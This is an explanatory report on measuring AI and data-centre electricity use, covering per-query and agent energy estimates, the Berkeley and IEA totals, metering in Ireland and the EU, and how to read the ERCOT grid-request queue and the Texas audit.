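*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) counts tokens instead of energy. Agents on coding tasks used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a coding chat, and runs that used more tokens were not more successful. Multiplying a per-query figure of 0.3 Wh by 1,200 would overstate an agent's energy use because most of its tokens are input that it repeatedly rereads.

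Luo and colleagues did meter complete agent tasks. They ran 50 software repairs from a standard test set on their server, and the repairs used about 830 Wh each on average. The caveat about batching applies here too. The server also had to wait while the agent ran commands and tests. During those waits, the graphics processors dropped from about 800 W to 150 W, but the rest of the machine kept drawing power.

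Fast Company Middle East misreported one of the agent figures, stating that Hausfather's median prompt used around 150 kilowatt-hours. He had calculated a mean, in watt-hours, so the published figure is a thousand times too high. Readers can spot the unit error because the article also gives his estimate that the prompt used 600 times as much energy as a chatbot query. At 0.24 Wh per chatbot query, 150 kWh would be more than 600,000 times as much.

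### Median and mean

The median shows how much energy a typical prompt uses. Estimating total energy requires the mean, because the total is the mean multiplied by the number of prompts. A few very long answers raise the mean a great deal but hardly affect the median.

At Oviedo and colleagues' median of 0.31 Wh per query, a billion queries a day would use 0.31 GWh, but they calculate a total of 0.7 GWh. Long answers raise the mean to about 0.53 Wh, and a 31% allowance for idle machines, uneven demand and networking accounts for the rest. If one query in ten were a long reasoning query, the total would reach 1.7 GWh a day, more than five times the total based on the median.

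Google's median is also unusual. Elsworth and colleagues rank the models behind the Gemini app by average energy per prompt, find the model that answers the middle prompt in that ranking, and publish that model's average. Almost half of all prompts could go to models that use far more energy, and the figure would still be 0.24 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues argue that a small number of prompts with high token counts, or on little-used models, would make the mean unrepresentative of a typical user. That is reasonable, but multiplying 0.24 Wh by Gemini's traffic does not give Gemini's total energy use.

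### Selective disclosure

Critics object mainly to the companies' choice of which numbers to publish. The climate writer Joshi argues in *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact* that Google could easily have released the mean, range and total along with the median. Google can evidently measure images and video too, but it published figures only for text, the least energy-intensive kind of output. Its total energy consumption has been rising, and the growth rate doubled between 2023 and 2024. Joshi adds that when Anthropic was pressed to say more about its energy use, it offered a post by Andy Masley, who has no access to its data.

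Joshi is right that a per-query median can't answer a question about totals, but some of his inferences are weaker. He infers that video uses a lot of energy because the figure leaves it out, but the omission isn't evidence of that. He also expects Google's total to be shrinking if each query uses so little, although the total can rise while energy per query falls if the number of queries grows fast enough.

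When reporters from MIT Technology Review asked for data in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all declined to give useful figures, according to Willison. The reporters turned to open models instead and got results from 0.03 Wh to 1.9 Wh per response, depending on the model's size. Couch thinks Google and Altman published just enough to seem to have answered the question.

Limited disclosures can still be useful. In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton welcomed Altman's number as a check on inflated estimates but noted that much was missing from it. The Kogod School of Business at American University calls Google's paper a useful starting point but not a gold standard. In Google's table of components, total energy is 1.72 times chip energy, and Bahi uses that ratio to adjust studies that metered only chips. The MIT Technology Review reporters had simply doubled the chip energy.

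AI companies have reasons to keep some of this data private, since figures on batch sizes and chip utilisation can reveal how efficiently they run their services. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* argues that they would gain from disclosure anyway. In its example, a firm that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model would report 13.4 tonnes of emissions if it estimated them from spending, but 3.2 to 4.5 tonnes if it used data from the provider. Watershed sells emissions accounting, so it benefits if this argument succeeds.

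*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) reports an experiment with 365 participants in which showing energy use multiplied the odds of choosing a smaller, more efficient model by more than 12. Participants who chose that model also rated its answers lower. The paper mistakenly gives the energy for an image in watts, a unit of power, and attributes half a litre of water to a single GPT-3 response, whereas the study it cites estimated that amount for 10 to 50 responses.

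### Multiplying up

Multiplying a per-query figure by the number of queries shows whether the total could matter for the grid. OpenAI reported a billion ChatGPT messages a day in December 2024, when the service had about 300 million users. By June 2026, according to Ostrovsky, it had roughly a billion weekly users. If each user sends as many messages as before, that makes about 3.3 billion a day, though people may well send more now.

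At 0.3 Wh each, the 3.3 billion messages sent to ChatGPT every day use about 1 GWh, or 0.37 TWh a year. At 3 Wh, they use 3.7 TWh a year. The 1.7 Wh mean that Oviedo and colleagues calculate for a mix with many reasoning queries gives about 2 TWh. The research firm Gartner expects the world's data centres to use 565 TWh in 2026, so ChatGPT messages would account for about 0.06% of the total at the lowest figure and 0.6% at the highest. The tenfold gap between the estimates therefore makes little difference to data centres' total consumption.

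The calculation leaves out most of AI companies' electricity use, including other companies' chatbots, AI answers in search results, image and video generation, and models inside business software. It also omits training and the experiments that precede it, which take many times as much computing as the final training run. Ostrovsky estimates that AI computing uses tens of gigawatts worldwide. Even 10 GW sustained for a year would be 88 TWh, more than 200 times the result for ChatGPT messages at 0.3 Wh each.

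Agents could change the result quickly. At Hausfather's 150 Wh per prompt, fewer than 7 million agent prompts a day would use as much energy as all 3.3 billion chat messages. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each sent 20 short messages and delegated 10 agent tasks a day, they would use about 550 TWh a year, nearly as much as all data centres use today. He offers this as an illustration of scale, and it relies on the least certain per-task value in his database.

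Revenue provides another check on the agent figures. Couch's figure of 1,300 Wh for a typical day corresponds to about $17.50 of use at list prices, or roughly 75 Wh per dollar. At that rate, the $10 billion a year that Anthropic was earning at the time implies an average draw of about 85 MW. Josh You, who made Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, put the power Anthropic used to answer requests at more than 80 MW. The 85 MW figure is only slightly above that minimum, and subscribers may get more tokens per dollar than list prices imply, so agents could use more energy than Couch's figures suggest.

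## Checking totals for data centre electricity

Per-query figures leave out most of the electricity that AI uses, so analysts estimate totals in other ways. Some count the equipment in data centres and multiply by the power it draws. Others scale up from a quantity that is easier to observe, such as internet traffic or company spending. Meter readings are the best evidence, but few countries publish them for data centres.

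### Counting equipment and scaling up

In an equipment count, which researchers call a bottom-up estimate, the analyst uses sales to work out how many servers are in use, multiplies that number by their average power and the hours in a year, and adds the electricity used by storage, network equipment and cooling. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) use this method in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* and consider it reasonably reliable for short-term forecasts, because buyers have already signed contracts for the next machines. Beyond that, analysts have to guess what companies will buy and how heavily they will use it. The method can also overstate current use, because it counts servers still in a warehouse waiting for a grid connection as running.

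A simpler method is to divide a network's electricity use by the data it carries, then multiply by the expected traffic. Suppose a network uses 1 TWh to carry 10 billion gigabytes, or 0.1 kWh per gigabyte. If traffic triples, the forecast is 3 TWh. But Mytton points out in *Data center energy and AI in 2025* that network energy depends on the number of ports on the devices. If the same devices can carry the extra data, consumption stays close to 1 TWh.

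Revenue and capital spending are also poor proxies for electricity use. According to the IEA, the major AI providers reported a fivefold increase in revenue over the past year, while the electricity use of AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. Scaling electricity use with revenue would have given an estimate more than three times the actual figure. Capital spending is misleading because companies pay for machines before the machines draw any power, and because part of the recent increase reflects higher prices for memory chips.

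Accurate measurements from a small area can still produce a wrong total when scaled up. Shehabi and colleagues describe a Swedish study that used readings from seven large data and telecoms centres, 15 offices, 58 shops and about 11,000 network sites. The researchers combined these with equipment statistics to estimate a global total, which is reliable only if Sweden's equipment is typical.

### How the Berkeley team reached 176 TWh

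In the Energy Act of 2020, Congress requested the report by Shehabi and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The team estimated how many servers were in use by adding up shipments over an assumed working life. According to IDC, manufacturers shipped about 3 million servers a year to US customers until 2016 and more than 6.5 million in 2022. The assumed life was 4.4 years up to 2019 and 5.7 years by 2023. With steady shipments, that change alone raises the estimated number of servers in use by 30%.

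The next input is the average power of each kind of server:

average power = operating power × share of time active + idle power × share of time idle

The team assumed that AI servers draw 70% of their rated maximum power when active and 20% when idle. It also assumed that servers used for training are active 80% of the time, and those that answer requests 40%. A server with eight H100 chips is rated at 10.2 kW, so under these assumptions it averages 6.1 kW if it trains models and 4.1 kW if it answers requests. Multiplying the number of servers by their rated power would overstate consumption, giving about 1.7 times the estimate for training and 2.5 times the estimate for answering requests.

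Some of these inputs have better support than others. The 70% comes from measurements of nine training runs, in which average power ranged from 4.6 to 7.8 kW per server. The idle value also comes from a measurement, which gave 18%. The team had no comparable data for answering requests, so it assumed half the activity of training.

The power draw of ordinary servers was also hard to estimate. Industry analysts told the team that a typical new two-processor server drew 1,000 W or more at full load, and one public database gave about 750 W. The team chose 600 W, the average in another database, after finding that the machines in the 750 W database had about three times as many processor cores as typical ones. That was a good reason, but a less careful team could have defended 1,000 W, which is two thirds higher.

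In 2023, by this count, servers used nearly 100 TWh, storage 16 TWh, network equipment around 6 TWh (a little over 3% of the total), and cooling and other building loads about 53 TWh (30%). These add up to roughly 175 TWh, which matches the published 176 TWh apart from rounding. Dividing 176 TWh by 4.4%, the data centres' share of US electricity, gives a national total of 4,000 TWh.

The allowance for building overhead, such as cooling, is another weak point. The team simulated cooling systems with data from 965 weather stations and got an average PUE of 1.4. The simulations assume that every system works as designed, which the team acknowledges is rarely true. Mytton gives an average of 1.58 for the same year, which would raise the total to about 199 TWh. The Berkeley average may still be right, because it gives more weight to large sites, which are more efficient.

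Readers can easily miss what a data centre total excludes. Shehabi and colleagues estimate cryptocurrency mining separately, so their 176 TWh leaves it out. Mytton lists global electricity use in 2022 as 240–340 TWh for data centres, 260–360 TWh for networks and 100–150 TWh for cryptocurrency. Adding all three gives 600–850 TWh, about two and a half times the figure for data centres alone.

### The range for 2028

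For 2028 the team varied four inputs and obtained 325 to 580 TWh, or 6.7% to 12.0% of US electricity:

- For chip shipments, it used two IDC forecasts made about a year apart. The lower one assumes that the surge in AI activity in late 2024 did not continue.
- Operating power for AI servers runs from 60% to 80% of the rated maximum.
- Training servers are active 75% to 85% of the time, and servers that answer requests 37.5% to 42.5%.
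- The PUE values vary by 10% in either direction.

Depending on the two assumptions about how companies run the machines, the formula above gives a training server an average power of 50% to 71% of its rated maximum. The same machines therefore use 42% more electricity at the high end than at the low end.

The team did not assign probabilities to the range, and 580 TWh is not a physical limit. IDC's shipment forecast rose so much in one year that the team used the earlier version as its lower bound and the later version as its upper bound. Another rise that large would push consumption even higher. If data centres run at 50% of capacity, as the team assumes, the range corresponds to 74–132 GW of capacity.

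Kneese and Woluchem (2025), in *Data Centers Aren’t the Future of American Prosperity*, a policy brief from the research institute Data & Society, write that "some forecasts" predict that data centres will make up 12% of energy demand by 2028, citing only the Berkeley report. They leave out the report's lower figure of 6.7% and the conditions behind the 12%, and they write "energy" where the report measures electricity. Electricity supplies only about a fifth of the energy Americans use, so 12% of electricity is roughly 2% or 3% of energy.

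The brief's next sentence has an error in the other direction. It cites the IEA for the claim that the sector's global energy needs grew by 12% in the past five years, but the IEA's figure was 12% a year, which compounds to 76% over five years. The brief also equates 54 GW of data centre capacity with the energy that the Hoover Dam generates in a quarter of a century, although gigawatts measure power, not energy. The dam's capacity is about 2 GW, so 54 GW equals the full output of about 26 Hoover Dams.

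Mytton's summary of the same report keeps both ends of the range and calls them projected scenarios, which takes only a few more words. A multiple also needs to be quoted with its baseline. Shehabi and colleagues cite a Boston Consulting Group estimate that data centres' share of US electricity could triple from 2.5% to 7.5% by 2030. A reader who remembers only "triple" and applies it to the Berkeley figure of 4.4% gets 13%.

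### The International Energy Agency's figures

The IEA's model also starts from server shipments and uses figures from Omdia, one of the Berkeley team's data suppliers, so the two estimates are not independent.

In April 2025 the IEA estimated that the world's data centres used 415 TWh of electricity in 2024 and projected about 945 TWh for 2030. Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver* repeats these figures and compares the 945 TWh with Japan's energy requirement. The comparison holds for Japan's electricity use, but electricity is less than a third of the energy the country uses.

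In its 2026 update, the IEA estimated that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and projected that they would use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. This central projection hardly changed, but the IEA now considers growth as rapid as in its highest 2025 case, in which consumption tripled by 2030, less likely because chips, memory, transformers and grid connections are all in short supply. It sees more room for growth after 2030 than it did in 2025, since manufacturers are expanding and energy-intensive uses such as agents are spreading.

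Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports the latest projection, roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030. It comes from the Stated Policies Scenario in the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November. The earlier projection of 950 TWh was the Base Case of a separate study, and rounding could account for part of the 5% difference, so the increase should not be treated as a measured acceleration. To reach 1,000 TWh from 485, consumption has to grow by 15.6% a year, a little less than it did in 2025.

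Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports the same outlook but puts emissions in the headline. Electricity use roughly doubles in the projection, so the two increases are not interchangeable. If both start from the same year, emissions per kilowatt-hour must fall by about a sixth.

Estimates of past consumption also disagree, which makes trends hard to measure. Mytton lists 205 TWh for 2018, from a group led by Eric Masanet, 350–500 TWh for 2021, from the Borderstep Institute, and 240–340 TWh for 2022, from the IEA. If these are read as a series, there appears to be a drop in 2022, but it comes from switching between research groups. Working back from 415 TWh in 2024 at 12% annual growth gives 210 TWh for 2018, close to Masanet's figure, and 295 TWh for 2021, well below Borderstep's range. A growth rate is only meaningful if both of its endpoints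 come from the same group and the same edition of its model. The 2015 article's forecast of 1,200 TWh for 2020 was far above all of these estimates.

### What the meters show

Ireland has the clearest national record because its Central Statistics Office uses readings from the network operator's meters and needs no assumptions about servers, activity or cooling. Data centres used 5% of the country's metered electricity in 2015, 21% in 2023 and 22% in 2024. Their consumption grew by 20% in 2023 and by 10% in 2024, when it reached about 7 TWh.

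Even these figures leave out some data centre electricity. A server room inside a bank or a hospital shares that building's meter, so it is missing from the data centre total. A meter at the grid connection also misses electricity that a site generates for itself, which will matter more as developers install their own gas turbines. Ireland's share can't be applied to other countries, because Ireland has a small grid and hosts many data centres that serve customers elsewhere. Data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 by the Berkeley count, and about 1.5% of the world's in 2024.

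The European Union has a wider scheme with larger gaps. Its revised Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy use, with the first reports due in September 2024. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. Many operators missed the first deadline, so the sum of the reports is a lower bound on the European total. The European Commission publishes only aggregates and keeps data for individual sites confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether a large site is missing.

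The survey that the EIA has proposed for 2027 would give the United States its first national check on the Berkeley model. Its 1 MW threshold is twice the European one, so a 700 kW site would count in Europe but not in the United States, and comparing the two totals would require an adjustment. Judging by the Berkeley team's figures, the US threshold would probably leave out a fairly small part of the electricity. Large cloud companies and firms that rent out data centre space accounted for almost 80% of server energy in 2023, and most of their sites are large. Companies' internal server rooms accounted for nearly 10%.

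Companies' own reports can fill some of the gap. The IEA estimates that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together used 110 TWh in 2024, 20% more than in 2023, but it had to infer Amazon's use from the company's water figures. Adding up company reports can also miss a rented site or count it twice, once for the landlord and once for the tenant. Mytton notes that Google rents space from other firms but publishes PUE only for the sites it owns and operates.

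### Local growth and national growth

Utilities' sales offer an indirect check on data centre electricity use where nobody publishes meter readings. *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association* (Koomey, 2026) compares January-to-July electricity demand in four major Ohio utilities' areas for each year from 2019 to 2026. Only AEP Ohio, which serves Columbus, had significant growth. The utilities have similar weather and share a state economy, so neither factor is likely to explain the difference. The cluster of data centres around Columbus is the obvious explanation, but the comparison does not prove it, because a utility's total includes every kind of customer.

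Koomey finds the same pattern across the country, with growth in parts of Virginia, Texas, Georgia, California and Ohio and none in many other states. He concludes that explosive growth is local and that media attention has made it look national. His compilation of EIA data shows no growth in US electricity use from 2018 to 2023, then 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025. He attributes the recent growth to general economic activity, electrification and data centres. Planners would build too little in Columbus if they relied on the national rate, and too much elsewhere in Ohio if they relied on AEP Ohio's rate.

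Data centres can use more electricity even when national demand is flat. The Berkeley team estimates that their use grew from 76 TWh in 2018 to 176 TWh in 2023. If that is right, flat national demand means that all other annual use fell by about 100 TWh, or 2.5%, between those years, which can't be seen from national totals alone.

US electricity use grew by 2.1% in 2024, or about 84 TWh. The Berkeley range implies that data centre electricity use grows by 13% to 27% a year, which would have added 23 to 48 TWh in 2024, between a quarter and just over half of the national increase. Both ends of the range are plausible, so the national data cannot narrow it. They would, however, rule out a claim that data centres added 100 TWh that year, unless other users had cut back.

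The 12% also depends on growth in national electricity demand. Dividing 325 TWh by 6.7%, or 580 TWh by 12.0%, gives almost the same national total for 2028, about 4,840 TWh. Shehabi and colleagues seem to have used a single forecast of national demand for both ends of the range, even though an extra 255 TWh of data centre load would presumably raise it. Reaching 4,840 TWh from 4,000 TWh in 2023 takes growth of 3.9% a year, and growth in the first two years was well below that. If growth stays at 2.4%, the total in 2028 will be about 4,490 TWh, and 580 TWh would be 12.9% of it. The share can therefore exceed the published range even if data centres use no more electricity than the team allowed for, so terawatt-hours are safer to quote than percentages.

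### How much of it is AI

A utility's meter records how much electricity enters a building, but not which servers used it or what they were doing. A cloud company may run AI, video and databases in the same hall, and a firm that rents out space or chips often does not know what its tenants compute. The European reporting rules don't require operators to report AI's electricity use separately either.

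Training leaves a trace in a data centre's power use. The Berkeley team's plot of eight servers training a model shows power dropping repeatedly as the machines wait for one another, and the IEA notes that AI data centres can swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. Ordinary billing meters hide these swings because they average over 15 minutes or more. Faster meters might identify a building devoted to training, but they would be much less useful where many customers' work overlaps. The companies could get better figures by metering their own machines, as Google did with those behind Gemini.

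Outsiders therefore estimate AI's share from the type of equipment. Shehabi and colleagues calculate that servers with GPUs or similar chips used less than 2 TWh in 2017 and more than 40 TWh in 2023. The 2023 share depends on what is counted. Forty TWh is 40% of the electricity that servers used and 23% of the data centre total. Including these servers' share of cooling and other building loads, at a PUE of 1.4, raises their use to 56 TWh, or 32% of the total.

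The IEA counts the electricity used by whole AI-focused data centres, which it defines as those with large numbers of servers that contain specialised AI chips. It projects that these sites will use about 465 TWh in 2030, somewhat more than three times their 2025 consumption. This implies that they used about 150 TWh in 2025, or just under a third of the world's data centre electricity. That share is close to the 32% from the Berkeley data, but the Berkeley figure counts servers rather than buildings and covers a different year and region.

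Equipment counts can overstate AI's electricity use because companies also use GPUs for scientific simulation and graphics. They can also understate it because some AI runs on ordinary processors. The Berkeley team includes a category for servers of this kind, but it cannot capture every AI task run on general-purpose machines. The IEA's method treats all the work in an AI-focused building as AI and leaves out any AI work elsewhere.

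The split between training and answering requests is even less certain. The Berkeley team assigned nearly 60% of AI servers' electricity in 2023 to answering requests. It used IDC's estimates of how buyers use their chips, split chips that do both kinds of work evenly between the two, and assigned the largest servers to training first. The result is close to the 60% that Google reported for its own AI energy between 2019 and 2021, but it does little to confirm Google's measurement because it depends on the even split and the allocation rule.

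## Judging requests for grid power

Meters and equipment counts cover the electricity that data centres already use, but planners deciding where to build lines and power plants also need to know how much the sites will use in five or ten years. They usually start from the large-load queue, the list of requests from very large users to connect to a grid. In Texas those requests rose from about 48 GW in 2023 to more than 474 GW by August 2026, over five times the state grid's record demand. Reuters reported both figures in a story that Allwork.Space also ran as *AI Infrastructure Boom Hits A New Bottleneck* (2026).

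Few people in the industry expect developers to build every project that has requested grid power. To turn the queue of requests into a forecast, a planner has to know how easily a company can file a request, how far each request has progressed and when the power is due.

### How a request joins the queue

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. Matthew Boms, who heads the Texas Advanced Energy Business Alliance, a trade group, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that a company joins ERCOT's queue by filling out an information form. He said speculators put their names down without doing the work of getting a data centre financed and approved. He expects many of the requests to come to nothing, although ERCOT has no exact number.

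The expensive steps come later. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) describes the older procedure, in which the company that owns the local transmission lines studied each project separately and sent the study to ERCOT for approval. The project then went through a stability assessment and finally needed ERCOT's approval to energise, permission to switch on. Separate studies work badly when hundreds of projects need the same spare capacity, because each result depends on whether the other projects go ahead.

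In June 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas, which regulates ERCOT, approved a replacement called Batch Zero, a single study of all sufficiently advanced projects of 75 MW or more. According to ERCOT's June newsletter, mature projects with finished studies count as "Base Load" and get all the power they asked for. ERCOT classes less advanced projects as "Studied Load" and works out how much of their demand the grid can serve. The rest wait for a later batch. To qualify, developers had to submit technical models and signed statements in July and post financial security.

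Estimates of the size of Batch Zero vary widely. ERCOT expected more than 100 GW to qualify as Base or Studied Load. In *ERCOT Large Load*, a press release from the energy data firm Enverus, Haubert (2026) put the figure at 21.7 GW in 55 projects. In August a lawyer at Bracewell (2026) said developers had submitted about 205 GW. The last figure is consistent with either of the others, because developers can submit projects that ERCOT later excludes.

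### Why queues hold more power than anyone will use

Suppose a developer wants to build one 500 MW campus but does not know which utility can connect it first. Filing with three utilities is cheap, and the developer can drop two requests later. Until then, the queues hold 1,500 MW of requests for a site that will use at most 500 MW. Each request is reasonable on its own, and The Next Web's *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests* also plays down deliberate deception as a cause of inflated queues.

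Other requests come from people who never intend to run a data centre. Land with a grid connection is worth more than land without one, so a landowner can profit from a place in the queue by selling the site to a builder. Duplicate requests were also hard to find in Texas, because the rules let a developer name an affiliate company instead of the ultimate owner.

Regulated utilities have a financial reason to accept high forecasts. They earn a return on the money they invest in lines and substations, so a forecast that justifies more building also raises their profits. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, reports that this profit model complicates attempts to screen out speculative projects. But a utility that builds for customers who never arrive can be left with unused assets and a dispute over who pays for them. Josh Price of the research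 firm Capstone, quoted in GlobeSt's *Phantom Data Centers Throw US Energy Planning Into Disarray* (2025), thinks that even those who benefit most from high projections have begun to worry about unaffordable rates.

A 2023 Texas law required ERCOT to plan with the forecasts that transmission companies submitted, according to S&P Global. Those forecasts included requests backed only by a letter from a company officer, with no signed contract. ERCOT's planners therefore had to use the numbers even if they doubted them.

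### The Texas queue by stage

In its April 2026 newsletter, ERCOT (2026) divided a queue of 445.8 GW into five stages. The stages are defined in ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026), published a month earlier.

| Stage | GW | Share of queue | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% | Requests with too little information to review, and power that ERCOT reviewed but did not approve |
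| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% | Requests whose studies ERCOT is checking |
| Requirements met | 22 | 5% | Requests that have met ERCOT's planning requirements |
| Approved, not operating | 3.2 | 0.7% | Power that has approval to energise but that ERCOT has not seen in use |
| In use | 5.9 | 1.3% | The highest consumption ever recorded at each site, added together |

Almost three quarters of the queue is in the first stage, where a developer has had to spend very little. Some of that power has been studied, though, because ERCOT moves any megawatts it cannot approve back into this category until somebody finds a way to connect them or the customer cancels. The 321 GW therefore includes both speculative requests and serious ones that the grid has no room for.

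The 5.9 GW in use also needs care. In the March update, ERCOT had approved 9,042 MW. Adding up each site's highest consumption in that month gave 3,883 MW, and the most the sites drew at any one moment was 3,801 MW. The 5.9 GW is higher because it takes each site's all-time maximum, whenever that occurred. The same group of sites can thus appear as 9.0, 5.9, 3.9 or 3.8 GW. (ERCOT's slides date the monthly readings to March 2025, apparently by mistake, since the update is from March 2026 and its approved total matches April's.)

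None of these figures covers every data centre in Texas. 451 Research estimates data centres' demand for utility power in the state at about 9.7 GW for 2025, according to S&P Global. ERCOT's large-load list probably leaves out many smaller and older sites that 451 Research includes.

The total also depends on how quickly ERCOT processes submissions. In March it had just received 137 new ones for about 140 GW by 2036 and had not yet added them to the queue. For June, ERCOT published a total of more than 438 GW in a fact sheet and "roughly 450+" GW in its newsletter. By August the total was 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres. The Next Web attributes all 474 GW to data centre developers, which overstates their share by roughly 47 GW.

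### A forecast that its publisher doubted

On 15 April 2026 ERCOT filed a preliminary forecast, which state law required, that demand in its region would reach 278,003 MW in 2029 and 367,790 MW in 2032. The forecast combined ERCOT's own economic forecast with figures that transmission and distribution companies supplied for their large and medium-sized customers. Data centres accounted for more than 235,000 MW of the 2032 total, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Can Texas' power grid handle the meteoric rise of AI data centers?*.

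ERCOT did not believe the forecast. Its chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said in a press release that it was higher than the growth he expected, and the release described it as "not a prediction of what will be built". In a letter quoted by Texas Scorecard, ERCOT told the commission it had concerns about using the values in any study of transmission or of whether Texas will have enough power. Two days after the filing, the commissioners agreed that the forecast was probably too high, The Texas Tribune reported.

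The official forecast put the 2026 peak at about 112 GW, while ERCOT's separate estimate for that summer was 90.5 to 98 GW, according to Utility Dive. The summer's highest demand was 91,134 MW, on 22 July, according to the preliminary figure in ERCOT's monthly overview. EIA's *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026) confirms it as 91.1 GW. The official forecast, published only months earlier, was 23% too high. The actual peak was within ERCOT's separate range, near the lower end.

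Errors appeared in the coverage almost at once. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Prelim Forecast* (2026) announced a "430% demand increase by 2032" from the current peak of 85.5 GW. The forecast is 4.3 times that peak, which is an increase of 330%. A reader who took the headline literally would calculate a forecast of 453 GW, which is too high by the entire current peak.

ERCOT's newsletter misdated the old record when it compared the forecast with "the 2026 system peak of 85,508 MW". ERCOT's press release correctly dates that record to 10 August 2023, and in April 2026 the summer peak had not yet happened. Anyone who relied on the newsletter would later have found two peaks for 2026, 85.5 and 91.1 GW, and might have missed that the record rose by 6.6% in three years. The July overview puts the new record 5,581 MW above the old one, but its own figures differ by 5,626 MW.

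### Two ways to cut the forecast

The commission's rules let ERCOT ask for an adjustment if it has actual realisation rates or other credible, independent evidence. A realisation rate is the share of requested power in use by the date given in the request. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026), a notice of 18 May, offered the commission two methods.

One method was to calculate a realisation rate from large computing sites that utilities had reported in 2025 and expected to switch on by 1 March 2026. ERCOT would have counted how many did so and applied the result to the rest of the forecast. The notice does not give the rate. The other method was to replace the utilities' large-load figures with those from Batch Zero. ERCOT recommended this method because the industry had scrutinised the Batch Zero criteria more closely.

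The year before, ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025) had used realisation factors of 100% for every load with a signed contract and 55.4% for those with only an officer's letter. It reduced data centres in the second group further, to 49.8% of what remained. A 100 MW data centre with only a letter therefore counted as 100 × 0.554 × 0.498 = 27.6 MW. After these and other adjustments, ERCOT's planning forecast for 2031 was 150 to 156 GW.

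Applying the 27.6% to all 235 GW of data centres in the 2026 forecast would leave 65 GW, and the 2032 total would fall from 368 GW to about 198 GW. This is only a rough estimate of the effect, because ERCOT's method would exempt contracted data centres and also cut other kinds of uncontracted load.

A success rate based on sites due by March 2026 could be too high or too low. Sites that utilities expected to open within about a year were probably under construction already, so their success rate may be too high for projects due in 2032. But a site that opens four months late counts as a failure on 1 March, although its demand still arrives. For late sites, it makes more sense to delay the forecast demand than to reduce it. An earlier version of ERCOT's 2025 forecast delayed each start by 180 days.

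On 18 June the commission chose Batch Zero and told ERCOT to build the new forecast on the Base Load figure. Commissioners argued that this would ground planning in actual numbers. It removes most of the speculative requests, but it could make the forecast too low, because Base Load covers only the mature projects and the grid will presumably be able to serve part of the Studied Load too.

The choice also left Texas without a usable large-load forecast for months. ERCOT did not expect the Batch Zero figures until mid-August. In the meantime, the commission let ERCOT skip its May report on generating capacity and its 2026 transmission plan. In September, Utility Dive cited an ERCOT forecast of 154 GW by 2035, less than half the April figure for 2032. A reader comparing the two could easily think ERCOT expected demand to collapse.

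### The freeze and the audit

On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data centre connections until the state had checked the projects. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) lists the consequences, including a pause on switching on large data centres and cryptocurrency sites and a delay to the Batch Zero classifications due on 7 August. The forecast the commission had chosen in June depended on those classifications, so the freeze delayed it too.

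The audit covers 250 to 300 projects with about 200 GW of future demand, according to ABC13's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). KWBU's *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) gives a larger count, probably because the governor's order also covers smaller sites, from 25 MW. In April, ERCOT had 157 of these smaller sites on record, totaling almost 8.8 GW. Developers must now disclose who ultimately owns each project, which should help ERCOT identify duplicate requests. They must also answer questions about public subsidies, water use and on-site power plants.

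Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026) reports that ERCOT plans to file the results on 10 December 2026, so at the start of that month it was still unknown how much of the 200 GW would remain after the audit. In August the law firm Gibson Dunn advised clients that the order had not yet affected the 9 April 2027 deadline for the Batch Zero results, but on 20 August an ERCOT executive, Chad Seely, told the commission that the study would not be done by that date.

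Rains (2026) reports in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* that state regulators had resumed reviewing data centre permits by 18 November. These are environmental permits, which a different agency handles, and they do not allow a site to draw power from the grid.

BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centre load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). These are upper figures for a delay of uncertain length, and they depend on a judgement about which projects are real. Seely counted only 17 projects, mostly data centres, that had passed every stage except approval to energise. Together they would draw 6.6 GW, but only after about five years of gradual growth.

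### Other queues, and what happens when requests cost money

Reuters added the Texas queue to about 270 GW of requests to ten large utilities in the Midwest, the Mid-Atlantic and the South, and reported a total of more than 700 GW. It compared this with industry estimates of current data centre power use, which are less than a tenth as high. But the total counts connections that companies have asked for, while the estimates cover power in use today. A closer comparison is with Berkeley's central forecast, which implies 148 GW of grid connections for all US data centres in 2030. The requests in these regions alone are nearly five times that.

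The 700 GW figure also combines requests counted in different ways. Utilities have no common standard for reporting requests, and Reuters notes that some disclose only projects with signed contracts while others include inquiries. BNN Bloomberg ran the same story as *Texas’ halt on powering data centres reflects U.S. reckoning over ‘ghost’ demand* (2026), and The Next Web summarised it, so the three articles count as one source.

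In August 2025, Sierra Club's *Fools Gold* (2025) reported a second total of about this size: two dozen utilities claimed developers had approached them about more than 700 GW of data centres. The environmental group took the figure from filings and investor presentations, and it included 156 GW of interest at one Texas company, Oncor. The two totals cover different utilities and dates, so neither confirms the other, and they do not show that requests stayed flat for a year.

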